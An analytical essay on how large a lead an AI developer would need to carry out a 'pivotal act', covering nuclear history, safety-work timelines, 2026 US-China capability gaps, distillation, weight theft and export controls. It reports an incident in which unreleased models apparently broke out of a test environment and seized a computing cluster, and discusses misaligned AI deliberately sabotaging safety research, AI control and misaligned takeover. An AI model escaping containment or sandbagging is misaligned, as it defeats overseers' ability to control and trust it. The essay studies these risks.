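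A leader might try to win without a strike by showing its rivals that resistance was hopeless. Pimpale notes that this could avoid any loss of life, but it would also reveal to the rivals what they had to counter. The rivals also might not believe the leader. AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) puts it, so countries are likely to disagree about how it has changed the balance of power. A leader could have a DSA that its rivals don't recognise, or believe it has one when it does not. Even a false belief could be dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that a country may move towards hair-trigger alert merely because it thinks an opponent can find its weapons.

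### The American atomic monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. Bostrom thinks it may have had a decisive military advantage during that time, or been in a position to get one. Yet it never turned its four-year lead into lasting control.

The United States could have done so by force, building up its arsenal as fast as possible and threatening to destroy the industry of any country that started a nuclear programme. For a few years, the philosopher Bertrand Russell seems to have advocated threatening the Soviet Union with nuclear war. The mathematician John von Neumann, who helped create American nuclear strategy, reportedly wanted to attack at once.

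It is unclear whether this would have worked. One member of the 2014 reading group argued that the United States could have dominated the world by using its few bombs on Soviet cities and quickly making more. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. It also had a good air force, which might have stopped the bombers, and it might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. If the second member was right, a four-year lead in nuclear weapons did not give the United States a DSA, because it had too few bombs and no certain way to deliver them.

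Another obstacle was the harm that trying to conquer the world by nuclear war would cause, which Bostrom describes as almost unthinkably large in moral, economic, political and human terms, even during the nuclear monopoly. Governments also tend to avoid gambles on this scale. A state will not usually risk all its territory for a 10% chance of a tenfold expansion. Bostrom expects a leader to be much more tempted to act if it can disarm every other country without killing anyone. He adds that a superintelligence pursuing its own goals might not share a government's caution.

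In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States offered to give up its nuclear monopoly and let a United Nations agency control uranium and thorium mining and nuclear technology. The permanent members of the Security Council would have given up their vetoes on nuclear matters, so that no great power could block its own punishment. Stalin rejected the plan because he saw that the other members could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies.

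The United States therefore had a clear lead and four years to act, but it may not have been able to override the Soviet Union, and it was unwilling to accept the consequences of trying. A lead in AI could turn out differently because AI might help its owner invent the next weapon, which an atomic bomb does not do.

### What different acts require

Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* lists questions to ask about any route to such an advantage, including which actors could take that route, what materials they would need, how long they would have to control the AI, and how others could counter it. The same questions are useful for comparing pivotal acts.

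| Kind of act | Advantage over rivals | What else it needs | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabling rivals' AI projects | A DSA or close to it, if nuclear powers own the projects | A way to reach every project and to survive retaliation | Retaliation, hidden projects, rebuilding |
| Defending everyone | Defences better than any rival's attacks | Manufacturing on a huge scale and access to other countries' systems | Attacks that are hard to defend against, or countries that refuse help |
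| Brokering an enforced agreement | Enough to make joining more attractive than competing | Support from the strongest governments and a way to check compliance | A capable rival that refuses or cheats |

An actor might be able to disable its rivals without a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) if its attack damaged only computers. A rival with nuclear weapons might decide that the damage did not justify a nuclear war. But it could also repair its computers and resume its work, so the leader would have to repeat the attack for as long as the danger lasted. The rival would learn more from each attack about how to stop the next one.

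An actor that defends everyone does not have to defeat any government, but it must convince governments that the defence is not preparation for an attack. Pimpale treats missile defence as essential to a disarming strike, because the defence would have to stop any weapons the strike missed. Rivals would therefore have good reason to fear a defence that covered only the leader.

Offering to share the defence may not reassure rivals. At the Reykjavík summit in 1986, Ronald Reagan offered to share the technology of his planned missile defence with the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev thought the offer was a ruse, because the Americans would not even share their technology for milking cows. An AI leader might have to hand over its defences before its rivals trusted it, and this could give away part of its lead.

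An enforced agreement requires the smallest advantage, but the governments that join still need a way to check on one another. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that an agreement relying on safeguards built into AI chips might not make countries feel secure, even if it removed the risk of loss of control. A country that started with a small lead could improve its AI so quickly that the others could never catch up, and the weapons it developed might then defeat their nuclear and conventional deterrents. A rival that expected this would have much the same reason to refuse as Stalin had in 1946. The leader would probably have to limit its own progress to persuade such a rival to join.

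If a nuclear-armed rival refuses anyway, the other countries can leave its AI projects alone, in which case the danger remains, or shut them down by force. Using force requires nearly the same advantage the leader would have needed to disable its rivals in the first place, although allies could now help provide it.

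## How much of the lead would safety work use?

In the earlier worked example, making the AI safe took 9 of the 13 months, but nobody knows the real figure. Published figures range from one month to several decades, partly because some writers describe how long the work would take and others describe how long they expect a leader to have.

A leader uses up its lead when it slows or stops developing more capable AI and works on safety while its rivals carry on. If a company is 12 months ahead and pauses for 8, it is only 4 months ahead when it starts again. A pause uses up lead even if it comes before the company has an AI that could carry out a pivotal act.

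### Why the work takes calendar time

A leader can do some safety research years in advance, but other research has to wait until the AI exists. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that people who study a weaker system often can't tell whether their results will hold for a stronger one. Researchers also expect most of today's alignment techniques to work only up to some level of capability, so a new generation of AI may need new methods.

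Hiring more people helps less when each step of the research depends on the one before. Nate Soares of MIRI, posting as So8res (2022), thinks in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* that either the problems must need little sequential work or the researchers must have a lot of time. Their managers also have to tell real solutions from fake ones while everyone is pressing them to move on.

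Some of the dangers need political solutions, which take a long time to reach. Better machine learning alone will not keep AGI away from people who would misuse it, or produce a treaty that stops the loser of a race from starting a preventive war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that democratic legislation takes time and public debate needs openness, whereas a race encourages secrecy. A leader might not have to finish this political work before acting, since a pivotal act that stopped other developers would leave time for the rest. But the leader would need at least enough political agreement to keep the act from starting a war.

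### Carlsmith's toy model

In *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes about alignment in a personal capacity, proposed a simple model with two quantities. The *safety range* is the highest level of capability that an actor can develop or deploy safely, and the *capability frontier* is the highest level it has reached so far. The actor is safe as long as its frontier stays below its safety range.

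Three abilities keep the capability frontier within the safety range. Safety progress raises the top of that range, risk evaluation lets the actor locate both the range and the frontier, and capability restraint holds the frontier back when it gets too close to the top of the range.

An example with invented numbers shows how much lead the restraint would use up in the model. Suppose a pivotal act requires an AI at level 20. The leader's frontier is at level 7 and rises by one level a month, while its safety range is at level 10 and rises by half a level a month. Both reach level 13 after 6 months. If the leader ignored safety, it would reach level 20 in month 13. To stay safe, it has to slow to the pace of its safety research from month 6 onwards, so it reaches level 20 in month 20, which uses up 7 months of lead.

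Safety work therefore delays the leader by 7 months, and this delay is the figure to use when calculating the required lead. A rival that is 4 months behind and ignores safety reaches level 20 in month 17, 3 months before the leader can safely do so.

The leader also has to know where its safety range is. If it overestimates the range by two levels, it will keep going at full speed until month 10, four months after it passed the true limit.

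Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the model to argue that a race makes much of today's safety research less useful. Researchers put a lot of effort into evaluating risks, for example by testing AI systems for deception or looking for hidden goals. But a company gains little from learning that its next system is dangerous if the race keeps it from stopping. A race also makes AI control less useful. Control is a set of methods for getting useful work from an AI that may be misaligned by monitoring and confining it. Most control researchers accept that these methods will fail above some level of capability, so control also depends on somebody being able to stop there.

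The model leaves out, among other things, that real systems have many abilities that improve at different rates. A system might be safe to use for programming long before it is safe for military planning. The model also makes the convenient assumption that the safety range rises steadily. If alignment depends on an idea that nobody has had yet, the range could stay where it is for years.

### Twice as fast, half as long

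Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue more generally that speed reduces safety. If racing makes AI development twice as fast, each generation of AI is at the frontier for half as long, so researchers have half as long to use it for safety research. They will have made less progress on safety by the time AI reaches any given level of capability.

In the example, doubling the speed of the frontier would bring level 20 within reach in 6.5 months. If safety research continued at its old pace, the safety range would still take 20 months to reach that level, so the leader would need 13.5 months of lead for safety instead of 7. Meanwhile, its lead over a rival four levels behind would shrink from 4 months to 2.

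This assumes that the amount of safety research done each month stays the same. If development is faster because the company has twice as many chips and researchers, and safety gets its usual share of both, the extra work each month could make up for the shorter time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect safety's share to shrink, because competition encourages companies to move people and computing power towards capabilities. They cite reports that OpenAI broke a commitment to give 20% of its secured computing power to its Superalignment team, which it disbanded in 2024.

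The exact figure of one half also assumes that each week of research is equally useful. If researchers find the most useful results in the first weeks with a new system, halving their time loses less than half the benefit. But if a series of experiments takes five months and a new system arrives after three, they may learn almost nothing before the experiments are out of date.

People who favour racing also argue that safety research depends on more capable AI. They say stronger systems are better to study and better research assistants, so slowing AI development would slow alignment research too. This is a good reason to doubt that safety research would get far if AI stopped improving today. But it doesn't refute the argument about speed, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum compare how much safety research has been done at each level of capability, not by a certain date. A slower developer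 gets the same AI research assistants later, but has longer to use them before reaching the next level.

The reply matters more for deciding when a leader should use its lead. Suppose three generations of AI make safety research 2, 4 and 8 times as fast as people working alone. If each generation lasts 3 months, the company gets the equivalent of 42 months of ordinary research. If it has time for one extra 3-month pause, it would gain the equivalent of 6 more months by pausing at the first generation, or 24 by pausing at the third.

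### A plan for a lead of 1 to 12 months

Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen have written a plan for how a company might use such a lead. The plan, which they call a very rough draft, supplements the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence. A reader has reorganised and summarised the plan in *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*.

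The scenario's plans are labelled by how much the people in charge are willing to do. Plan A is the agreement with China. In Plan B, the American government is willing to sabotage rival projects to gain time. Plan C is for a responsible company that is 1 to 12 months ahead and willing to slow down for several months. In Plan D, the leading company may refuse to slow down at all, and its safety team has to do what it can. Plan S is a much longer halt. Greenblatt and Larsen wrote their supplement for Plan C, which is closest to the case of a leader with uncooperative rivals.

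They would have the company keep improving its AI until, with some further work, it could take over both AI development and safety research from people. The company would then stop increasing the AI's general abilities and spend most of its lead making this system trustworthy. After that, it would let the AI run the project, since the AI could work much faster than the company's staff.

As in the example of the three generations, pausing later gives the company better research assistants, but it also means accepting more danger before the pause. A company that can no longer control its AI might have to pause earlier, and one with an unusually long lead would have enough time to do so. Greenblatt and Larsen see less benefit in making the AI more capable before the handover. They think the main limit by then would be people's ability to understand and check the research, so a smarter AI would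 not produce usable results much faster.

If American companies have such poor security that China advances mainly by copying their models and algorithms, then China will slow down when they do, and slowing down will use up almost none of their lead. The companies could go at whatever speed China would manage by itself and use the extra time for safety. Such a leader isn't far ahead in any useful sense, but it can spend longer on safety work than its lead in months would suggest.

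The company must keep some of its lead for after the handover, because its AI will still have to design safe successors while staying ahead of competitors, or else stop them. Ways to stop them include giving them a cheap solution to alignment, persuading governments to regulate them, and sabotaging their projects. Stopping every competitor would almost be a pivotal act, and the company would have to do it in what was left of its 1 to 12 months.

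Greenblatt and Larsen think a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome even if the company follows the plan, and they expect real companies to behave much less sensibly. They treat a lead of under a year as too short for the safety work needed, and ask how best to use it.

They also consider a company that gives up all of its lead. It would stop improving its AI, put everything into safety research and give the results to whichever competitor was in front. Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks*, a plan for an imaginary responsible developer, allows for the same possibility. Such a company could not carry out a pivotal act itself, and Greenblatt and Larsen think its competitors might not use the results properly.

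### Can AI shorten the work?

If AI does most of the safety research, a small lead might be enough. OpenAI's Superalignment team planned to build an automated researcher of roughly human ability and use it to align stronger systems. Google DeepMind also hopes to use AI to improve human oversight of AI, or even to make some of that oversight unnecessary.

How much time AI saves depends on how much of the work people still have to do. Suppose that in the 9 months of safety work from the earlier example, people spend 3 months checking results and deciding what to trust. If AI makes everything else ten times as fast, the other 6 months shrink to 0.6 and the total is 3.6 months. Even an infinitely fast AI could not reduce the total below 3. Preparing and carrying out the act would add 4 months, for a total of 7.6, but the leader has only 4. Even if the leader did all the preparation during the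 safety work, it would still be slightly too late.

AI will probably be most useful where people can easily check the answer. Greenblatt and Larsen give the example of treaty verification systems, where one team can design a safeguard and another can try to break it. Conceptual research is harder to check, and AI may also be worse at it. If so, by the time AI is good enough at conceptual safety research to take over from people, it may already have sped up capabilities research enormously. The leader would then be trying to align its AI when its rivals could catch up fastest.

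A misaligned AI might also do the research badly on purpose. In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, describes how Plan A is meant to deal with this. The AI would be kept in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying its weights out would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries would watch everything it did and report anything suspicious to people. People would first use this imperfectly trusted AI to make one they could trust further, and only then give that new AI the hardest alignment problems.

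Plan A has far more AI labour than a single company could expect. Alexander talks of putting tens of billions of researcher-years into alignment, yet Plan A still calls for years of calendar time. If that is right, safety work is slow because people need time to find out which results they can believe, not because there are too few researchers. A leader working alone would have the same difficulty and much less time.

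Supporters of a long halt doubt that using AI to speed up alignment research would work at all. They tend to think that any AI able to do the hard parts would already be too dangerous to trust. Experiments can test part of this, for instance by measuring whether current AI systems can repair faults that people already know how to detect. Success would make it more likely that AI can shorten some of the work, but it would not show whether AI could find faults that a superintelligence was trying to hide.

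### Months, years or decades

The published figures are for quite different situations.

| Source | Situation | Time | In months |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* (2026) | A responsible company leads and its rivals keep going | Most of a lead of 1 to 12 months | Less than 12 |
| So8res (2022) | An organisation reaches AGI with a large technical lead | For example, three years rather than six months | 36 rather than 6 |
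| *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* (2026) | Powerful AI and a huge, well-funded effort make it possible to run human minds as software | 3 to 5 years | 36 to 60 |
| AI Futures Project (2026) | The United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 | 10 years | 120 |
| A comment on *AI 2040* (2026) | Governments severely restrict the supply of computing power | 15 to 30 years | 180 to 360 |
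| Another comment on *AI 2040* (2026) | A long halt, as in Plan S | More than 25 years | More than 300 |

Several of these figures describe how much time a plan would make available, and are weak evidence of how much the work needs. The 1 to 12 months is the lead Greenblatt and Larsen assume the company has. Soares gives three years as an example of what a larger lead would allow. He also thinks success very likely requires either that only one organisation can build AGI for several years, or that all the organisations that can build it are cautious and friendly.

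The ten-year length of Plan A also partly reflects a judgement about how long an agreement could last. Alexander worries that the deal would collapse if it lasted too long, as arms control treaties have done. Plan A estimates that either country could hide about 1.5% of its computing power, and that a secret project using it would need somewhat more than a decade to produce a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). Meanwhile, better chips and algorithms would make dangerous AI easier to build in secret.

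Alexander says the two countries would pause in the mid-2030s, when AI matched the most brilliant people, and spend about ten years on alignment. But he also gives 2040 as a possible date for handing some powers of government to the AI, which would leave only about five years. The handover would remove the danger of the deal breaking down, and he would then be content to wait until 2100 for superintelligence if the AI said it needed that long. So his ten years are closer to the longest delay he thinks is prudent than to an estimate of how long alignment takes.

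The decade is also meant for more than technical research. Kokotajlo told Axios that delay would give society more time to prepare for superintelligence and solve the problems it brings. A leader that only wanted its AI to carry out one limited act would not have to solve all of those problems first. It might need less time than Plan A allows, if it could make the AI safe for that act without having to make it safe for everything else.

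MIRI's researchers favour a worldwide halt until there is good reason to believe AI development can resume without a catastrophe, which they think may take decades. One commenter on the scenario *AI 2040* who shares their pessimism suggests that we may be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon. The commenter wants to use the time to make people more intelligent, so that wiser people can decide what to do. One of the scenario's authors replied that raising the whole population's intelligence by as much as the commenter had in mind would be almost impossible within 30 years and very unlikely within 60.

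The disagreement is mostly about what kind of work remains. If today's methods are nearly good enough for an AI of roughly human ability, and that AI can be trusted to help with the next one, a few months at the right moment could make a large difference. Yudkowsky's example of six months with a textbook from the future is an extreme version of this case. If alignment needs a new science, nobody can say how long it will take, and a few extra months will hardly affect the result.

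People also disagree about how safe is safe enough. Greenblatt and Larsen's company goes ahead despite substantial risk, because it expects less careful competitors to take over if it waits. MIRI wants good evidence of safety first. The two could agree about how fast the research would go and still recommend pauses whose lengths differ by decades.

Most of the delays in the table require rivals to cooperate. Under Plan A, both countries slow down together, so neither has to use up its lead. 80,000 Hours describes a further safeguard in which computing power built after the deal would be destroyed if the deal broke down. The longer halts also need other countries to take part. One organisation could in principle take Soares's three years alone, but it would need a longer lead than the 24 months that Anthropic hopes export controls could secure over China.

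## How large are the leads in 2026, and how are they lost?

In 2026 the leading American AI companies are usually only weeks ahead of one another. Most measurements put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. The leader in the earlier worked example needed 13 months.

### Between American companies

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since 2023 the model with the highest score has always been American. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive*, OpenAI's GPT-4 led for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026 the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median model held it for about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 held it the longest of any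 model since GPT-4, for just over three months.

These figures don't show how far behind the runner-up was, since a rival trailing by one point can take the lead with a small improvement. A model's time in first place also ends when its own company replaces it with a better one, even though the company is still ahead. Seven weeks is therefore only a rough guide to how long a company can expect to have something its rivals lack.

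A company that wanted to carry out a pivotal act alone would have very little time unless the other American companies held back. If they did, the nearest uncooperative rival would probably be in China.

### Open-weight and Chinese models

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Many of the strongest open-weight models in 2026 come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI, so the gap between open and closed models is much the same as the gap between China and the United States.

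Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several estimates of the gap. The British AI Security Institute published its own estimate in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated the gap in its evaluations of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) and GLM-5.2 (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). The newest estimate is in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, from December.

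| Source | Date | What it compares | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to 2025 | Chinese and American models, general ability | 7 on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Open and closed models, general ability | About 3 |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, general ability | About 8 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open and closed models, general ability | 4 |
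| AISI | July 2026 | Open and closed models, cyberattacks only | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models | About 6 in general, 4 on cyberattacks |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Open and closed models, cyberattacks only | 6 to 7 |
| 80,000 Hours | December 2026 | Chinese and American models, dozens of tests | About 6.5 |

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it. On a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI gives less weight to the second result because it has few such networks. Both gaps were smaller than the 6 to 10 months AISI had measured through most of 2025.

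It is unclear whether open models are still catching up. The models that GLM-5.2 matched came out before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. Epoch's October figure is higher than AISI's figure for short tasks, so the gap may have widened again, but the two organisations used different tests.

A single release can also make the gap look smaller than it is. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on important tests. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) took this as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink. But as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*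 reports, the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3's ability to exploit software flaws and found it far behind the American leaders. The release therefore did not refute Amodei's estimate, which was about cyber capabilities, though the test was too small to confirm it. It used only 41 tasks from one benchmark, and CAISI warns that this makes the result less certain than those for other models.

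### What a few months are worth

The value of a lead in months depends on how fast AI is improving. A common measure of AI ability is the length of task an AI succeeds at about half the time, where length is how long a skilled person would take. Several estimates from 2026 suggest that this length doubles every four months. At that rate, a leader four months ahead has AI that can do tasks twice as long as its rival's can. An eight-month lead makes them four times as long, and a one-year lead eight times. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, uses a doubling time of about seven months, at which a four-month lead would mean tasks only about 50% longer.

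On Epoch AI's index, the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since 2024, so four months should add about five points. Yet Epoch found that open models were on average four months and 8 points behind in early 2026. Both gaps are possible if the frontier moved unusually fast in those months or advanced in large jumps. With large jumps, a follower can match a four-month-old model just after a new one has far surpassed it. Using a different index, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2, which scored 51, had matched a model only 3.4 months older. The best closed model by then scored 60.

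CAISI treats AI models like students taking an exam. It estimates an ability *θ* for each model and a difficulty *δ* for each task, and takes the chance of success to be:

*p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))*

It then converts ability to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 800 and GPT-5.5 about 1,260. This 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving.

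A rival this far behind can still do serious damage. Epoch AI's collection includes an experiment in which GLM-5.3, the open model it placed six to seven months behind on cyberattacks, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but had not yet sent them to users. Each attack cost about $1,000.

### Why the published gaps may be wrong

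Developers choose which results to publish, and they may tune their models to well-known tests. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro about two months behind the American frontier, whereas CAISI found a gap of eight months. On a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Both scored 96% or more on three public sets of school mathematics problems, so those tests could hardly show a gap.

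*How far behind are open models?* compared public tests with private ones and concluded that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. If that is right, a gap that appears to be four months on public tests may be seven or eight.

Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, objects that a few of CAISI's tests have a huge effect on the overall score, and that CAISI and Epoch run the models in very simple set-ups instead of the coding tools that developers train them to use. CAISI committed to its list of tests beforehand, so it did not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly, but a different list might still have produced a different gap. AISI thinks its own set-up slightly underestimates the best that open models can do.

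Some popular figures are hard to interpret. War on the Rocks cites a gap of 2.7% on Arena, where people vote for the better of two AI answers, down from 17% in 2023. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) gives the scores behind the newer figure as 1,503 and 1,464. If these work like chess ratings, people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. A percentage difference between two such ratings means very little, and votes on chatbot answers are poor evidence of how good a model is at hacking or AI research.

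The comparisons also leave out models that companies have not released. Suppose an American company uses each new model internally for four months before releasing it, and its Chinese rival does so for one month. If the rival releases an equivalent model six months after the American company does, the true lead is nine months. If the waiting times were reversed, the lead would be three months. IFP expects that the gap between a company's internal and public models could grow if the company automates its research, so release dates may become a worse guide to the true lead.

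Restrictions on public models can also hide part of a lead, because someone who tests only the public version may mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. CAISI tested American models with some of their safeguards switched off to reduce refusals.

A country may have a large lead over a rival with equally good models if it can run many more copies. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times China's computing power for AI. Cheaper Chinese models offset some of this advantage. In AISI's network test, a run with GLM-5.2 cost about $46, compared with $85 for the closed models it roughly matched. If prices reflect the computing power used, the United States could run about 9 times as many copies as China.

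scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, notes that published gaps usually look backwards. How long the rival will need to catch up, which matters more to a leader planning a pivotal act, depends on the rival's future chips, talent and help from AI.

### Publication, staff and training data

A company that publishes a model's weights immediately loses its lead in that model and cannot take the copies back. The leading American companies keep the weights of their best models secret, but Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how other knowledge spreads through gossip, staff moves and attempts to reconstruct methods from public information. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, find that the gap between open and proprietary models opens and closes in cycles as rivals reverse-engineer each advance.

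Staff moves probably do more to keep American companies level with one another than to help China. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites research on 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom still did in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much and have fewer chips to test new ideas. However, the heads of AI research at some Chinese companies returned from the United States, and one person who knows which methods work can save a company months of failed experiments. China also trains many researchers who never leave. According to 80,000 Hours, more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees there, and a growing number stay to work.

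Companies can also buy some of what they need to catch up. Developers increasingly improve their models through post-training, in which a model already trained on a huge amount of text practises particular kinds of work. Qian cites an estimate that post-training used about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 and is projected to use 55% by late 2026. Post-training requires specialised data, which China's own suppliers are only beginning to produce. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported that American firms were helping to supply the data used to train Chinese models.

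### Distillation

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger one's answers, is much cheaper than discovering everything independently, and it doesn't require access to the stronger model's weights. Developers often distil their own large models into smaller ones, and Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* notes that the practice can be good for competition. The dispute is about companies that copy a competitor's model in violation of the competitor's terms of service.

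OpenAI and Anthropic both accused Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models in February 2026, and the White House alleged "industrial-scale campaigns" in April. Toner (2026) told the Senate that the most detailed report came from Anthropic. Anthropic identified DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, and counted more than 16 million exchanges through more than 24,000 accounts. The House committee went further in November and found that much of China's apparent progress rests on such extraction.

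It is uncertain how much distillation shortens the lead. According to Heffernan, the Institute for Progress estimates that 16 times as much computing power would give the United States a lead of about 13 months if nobody distilled its models, and that distillation cuts this lead by about half. That would explain why the present gap is about six and a half months, but smuggled chips, talented engineers and ordinary imitation could account for part of the narrowing. Most of those accusing Chinese companies of distillation are also their competitors, or politicians who want tougher rules. China's embassy has called accusations that Moonshot distilled models and used chips illicitly entirely unfounded.

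Rivals can distil a model only if they can query it. A leader can prevent this by keeping its best model to itself, but it then gives up the income from selling access. Its rivals would have to make the next advance themselves, which might take longer than their present lag suggests, though they would keep what they had already learned. CNAS (2026), a report from an American security think tank, warns that each generation of models lets Chinese developers lock in gains, which could matter more once AI speeds up AI research.

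### Theft of model weights

Unlike distillation, theft can give a rival a model that its developer has never released. The rival still needs chips to run the model, and may not know how to train a better one.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the American policy research institute RAND, defines five levels of security by the attackers a company should be able to stop at each level.

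| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and dishonest insiders |
| 4 | The leading state hacking agencies in their routine operations |
| 5 | The most capable states, when the theft is a top priority |

*AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo's team, puts the fictional company OpenBrain at security level 2 in early 2026. OpenBrain is working towards level 3, but defence against states is a distant prospect, and China steals its model weights the following year. The security level was a guess about what real companies would be like. Outsiders can't easily check it, because companies have good reasons to keep the details of their security secret.

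An incident in July 2026 gives some support to the guess. According to IFP, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and took over one of the company's computing clusters. A company ready for a top-priority operation by a foreign state should have been able to contain this attack, although it came from inside and does not show how well OpenAI protects its weights. IFP still recommends that the government and its research centres agree on guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility.

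There is much less public evidence of theft than of distillation. This is only slightly reassuring, since a state that had stolen a model would want to hide the theft. A leader that must keep its lead for 13 months against a determined state would probably need to reach level 5 before it trained the model.

### Export controls

American export controls restrict China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. These controls can preserve part of a lead even when secrets leak, because a rival that has copied a method or model still needs computing power to use it.

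AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tentatively estimated that export controls make computing power about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. If 16 times as much computing power is worth 13 months, as the Institute for Progress estimated, then 1.6 times as much is worth about two months. The full effect of the controls is probably larger, since they also limit how many chips a Chinese company can get at any price.

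A large advantage in chips has so far produced a fairly small lead in time. According to the same article, the United States has five times China's computing power but leads by only three to six months, partly because each country's chips are spread across many companies and uses. A Chinese company can gather enough chips for one important training run. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains that export controls affect individual training runs less than they affect a whole country's AI industry. The controls may therefore do more to limit how many copies of a model China can run than to delay the model itself. That limit would still help a leader if its rivals needed a great many copies to block a pivotal act.

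China cannot easily make up the shortage at home. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment* reports a projection that Huawei will supply 2% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2027, half the 2026 figure. Qian points out that abundant electricity helps Chinese companies run less efficient chips but doesn't replace the advanced chips and memory they lack. They can still smuggle American chips or rent them in other countries' data centres, and RAND criticises American officials for taking months to close these loopholes after being warned about them.

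Chip controls and defences against distillation depend on each other. War on the Rocks argues that distillation makes the controls insufficient, since a company that imitates a finished model needs much less data and computing power than the company that created it. Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months, assuming that the United States deals with both. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported tighter rules on renting chips and stronger defences against distillation, and suggested that the gap might grow to nine months. Ahmed gives no source for that figure, and a nine-month lead would still leave the leader in the worked example four months short.

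## Would AI that does AI research widen a small lead?

AI that does AI research can give the leader a much bigger advantage from a small lead, even if the lead in months stays the same, as with Kokotajlo's two accelerating cars. The lead in months grows only if the leader progresses faster than its rival does at the same stage, for instance because it has more chips.

### The feedback loop

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models how AI can speed up its own development. In the model, researchers find a better algorithm, which reduces the computing power needed to train an AI to a given level. Their company can then train a more capable AI on the chips it already has. That AI helps the researchers find the next improvement sooner, and the cycle repeats.

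Progress accelerates without extra researchers or chips only if the cycle is strong enough. Cunningham and colleagues measure its strength with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. Their condition for acceleration is:

*a + (b × c) > 1*

Here *a* is the effect of existing algorithms on the pace of new improvements, *b* is the effect of better algorithms on the AI's capability, and *c* is the effect of that capability on the pace of new improvements. If the total is 1, progress is exponential. If it is less than 1, the growth rate falls over time unless the company adds people or chips.

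If *a* is 0.4, *b* is 0.8 and *c* is 0.5, the total is 0.8 and growth slows. If AI takes over more of the research and *c* rises to 1, the total becomes 1.2 and growth speeds up. In industries from farming to semiconductors, *a* alone is well below 1 because ideas get harder to find. Acceleration therefore depends on how much the AI contributes.

### How acceleration changes the gap

When two actors' capabilities grow exponentially at the same steady rate, the ratio between them stays constant. For example, if capability doubles every four months, a leader four months ahead is always twice as capable as its follower.

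The ratio rises under faster growth. A simple example is a leader with a capability of 1/(*T* − *t*), where *t* is the present date in months and *T* is the date at which the formula becomes infinite. A follower four months behind has a capability of 1/(*T* − *t* + 4).

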